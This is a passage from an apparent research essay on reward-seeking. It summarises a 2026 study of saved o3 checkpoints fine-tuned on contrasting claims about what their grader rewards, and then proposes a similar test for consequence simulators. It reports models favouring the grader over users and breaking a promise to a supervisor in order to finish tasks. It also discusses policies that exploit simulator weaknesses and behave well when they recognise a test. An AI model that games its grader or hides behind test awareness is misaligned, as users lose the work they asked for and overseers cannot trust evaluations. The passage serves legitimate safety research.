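All of these methods become less reliable if a policy learns to infer what its evaluator rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved during a capabilities-focused training run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented articles and memos. For example, one copy learned that the program grading its code rewarded one coding style while users preferred another, and the other copy learned the opposite. If each copy then wrote code in the style it had learned the grader rewarded, the model was putting the grader's criteria ahead of users' preferences.

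Later versions sided with the grader more often, on average, across 14 coding tests. Their behavior changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), also describes an honesty test in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise.

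| Saved version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing | Broke it after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before fine-tuning as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. Most of the difference between the two fine-tuned copies therefore came from the one that learned that the grader rewards honesty.

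These results suggest that a policy could eventually target a simulator's weaknesses deliberately, without first finding them by chance through varied outputs. Such a policy might also behave well whenever it recognised a test. Højmark and colleagues describe models that treated a stated grader preference as a trap and changed their answers. A fact swap avoids this problem because it tests the simulator on messages the policy has already written. Anchor outcomes from ordinary use should also be harder to recognise as a test than a staged conversation.

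The study doesn't show that any policy has done this to a consequence simulator. The evidence that the tendency grows during training comes from one run of one model, mostly on short coding tasks, and the increase was weaker and less certain on two of the four main tests. The researchers also told the models what the grader preferred. Finding an unknown error in a simulator is a different skill, and the policy in SocioHack guessed no better than chance which plans its simulator would favour.

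A more direct experiment would apply the same method to a policy trained on simulated consequences. Researchers could make two copies of each saved version of the policy and teach them opposite claims about which plans the simulator predicts will succeed. For example, one copy could be taught that the simulator predicts success for plans with weekly targets, and the other that it predicts success for plans without them. The researchers would then check whether later versions follow the claims more closely in their advice, even when the user has asked for the other kind of plan.
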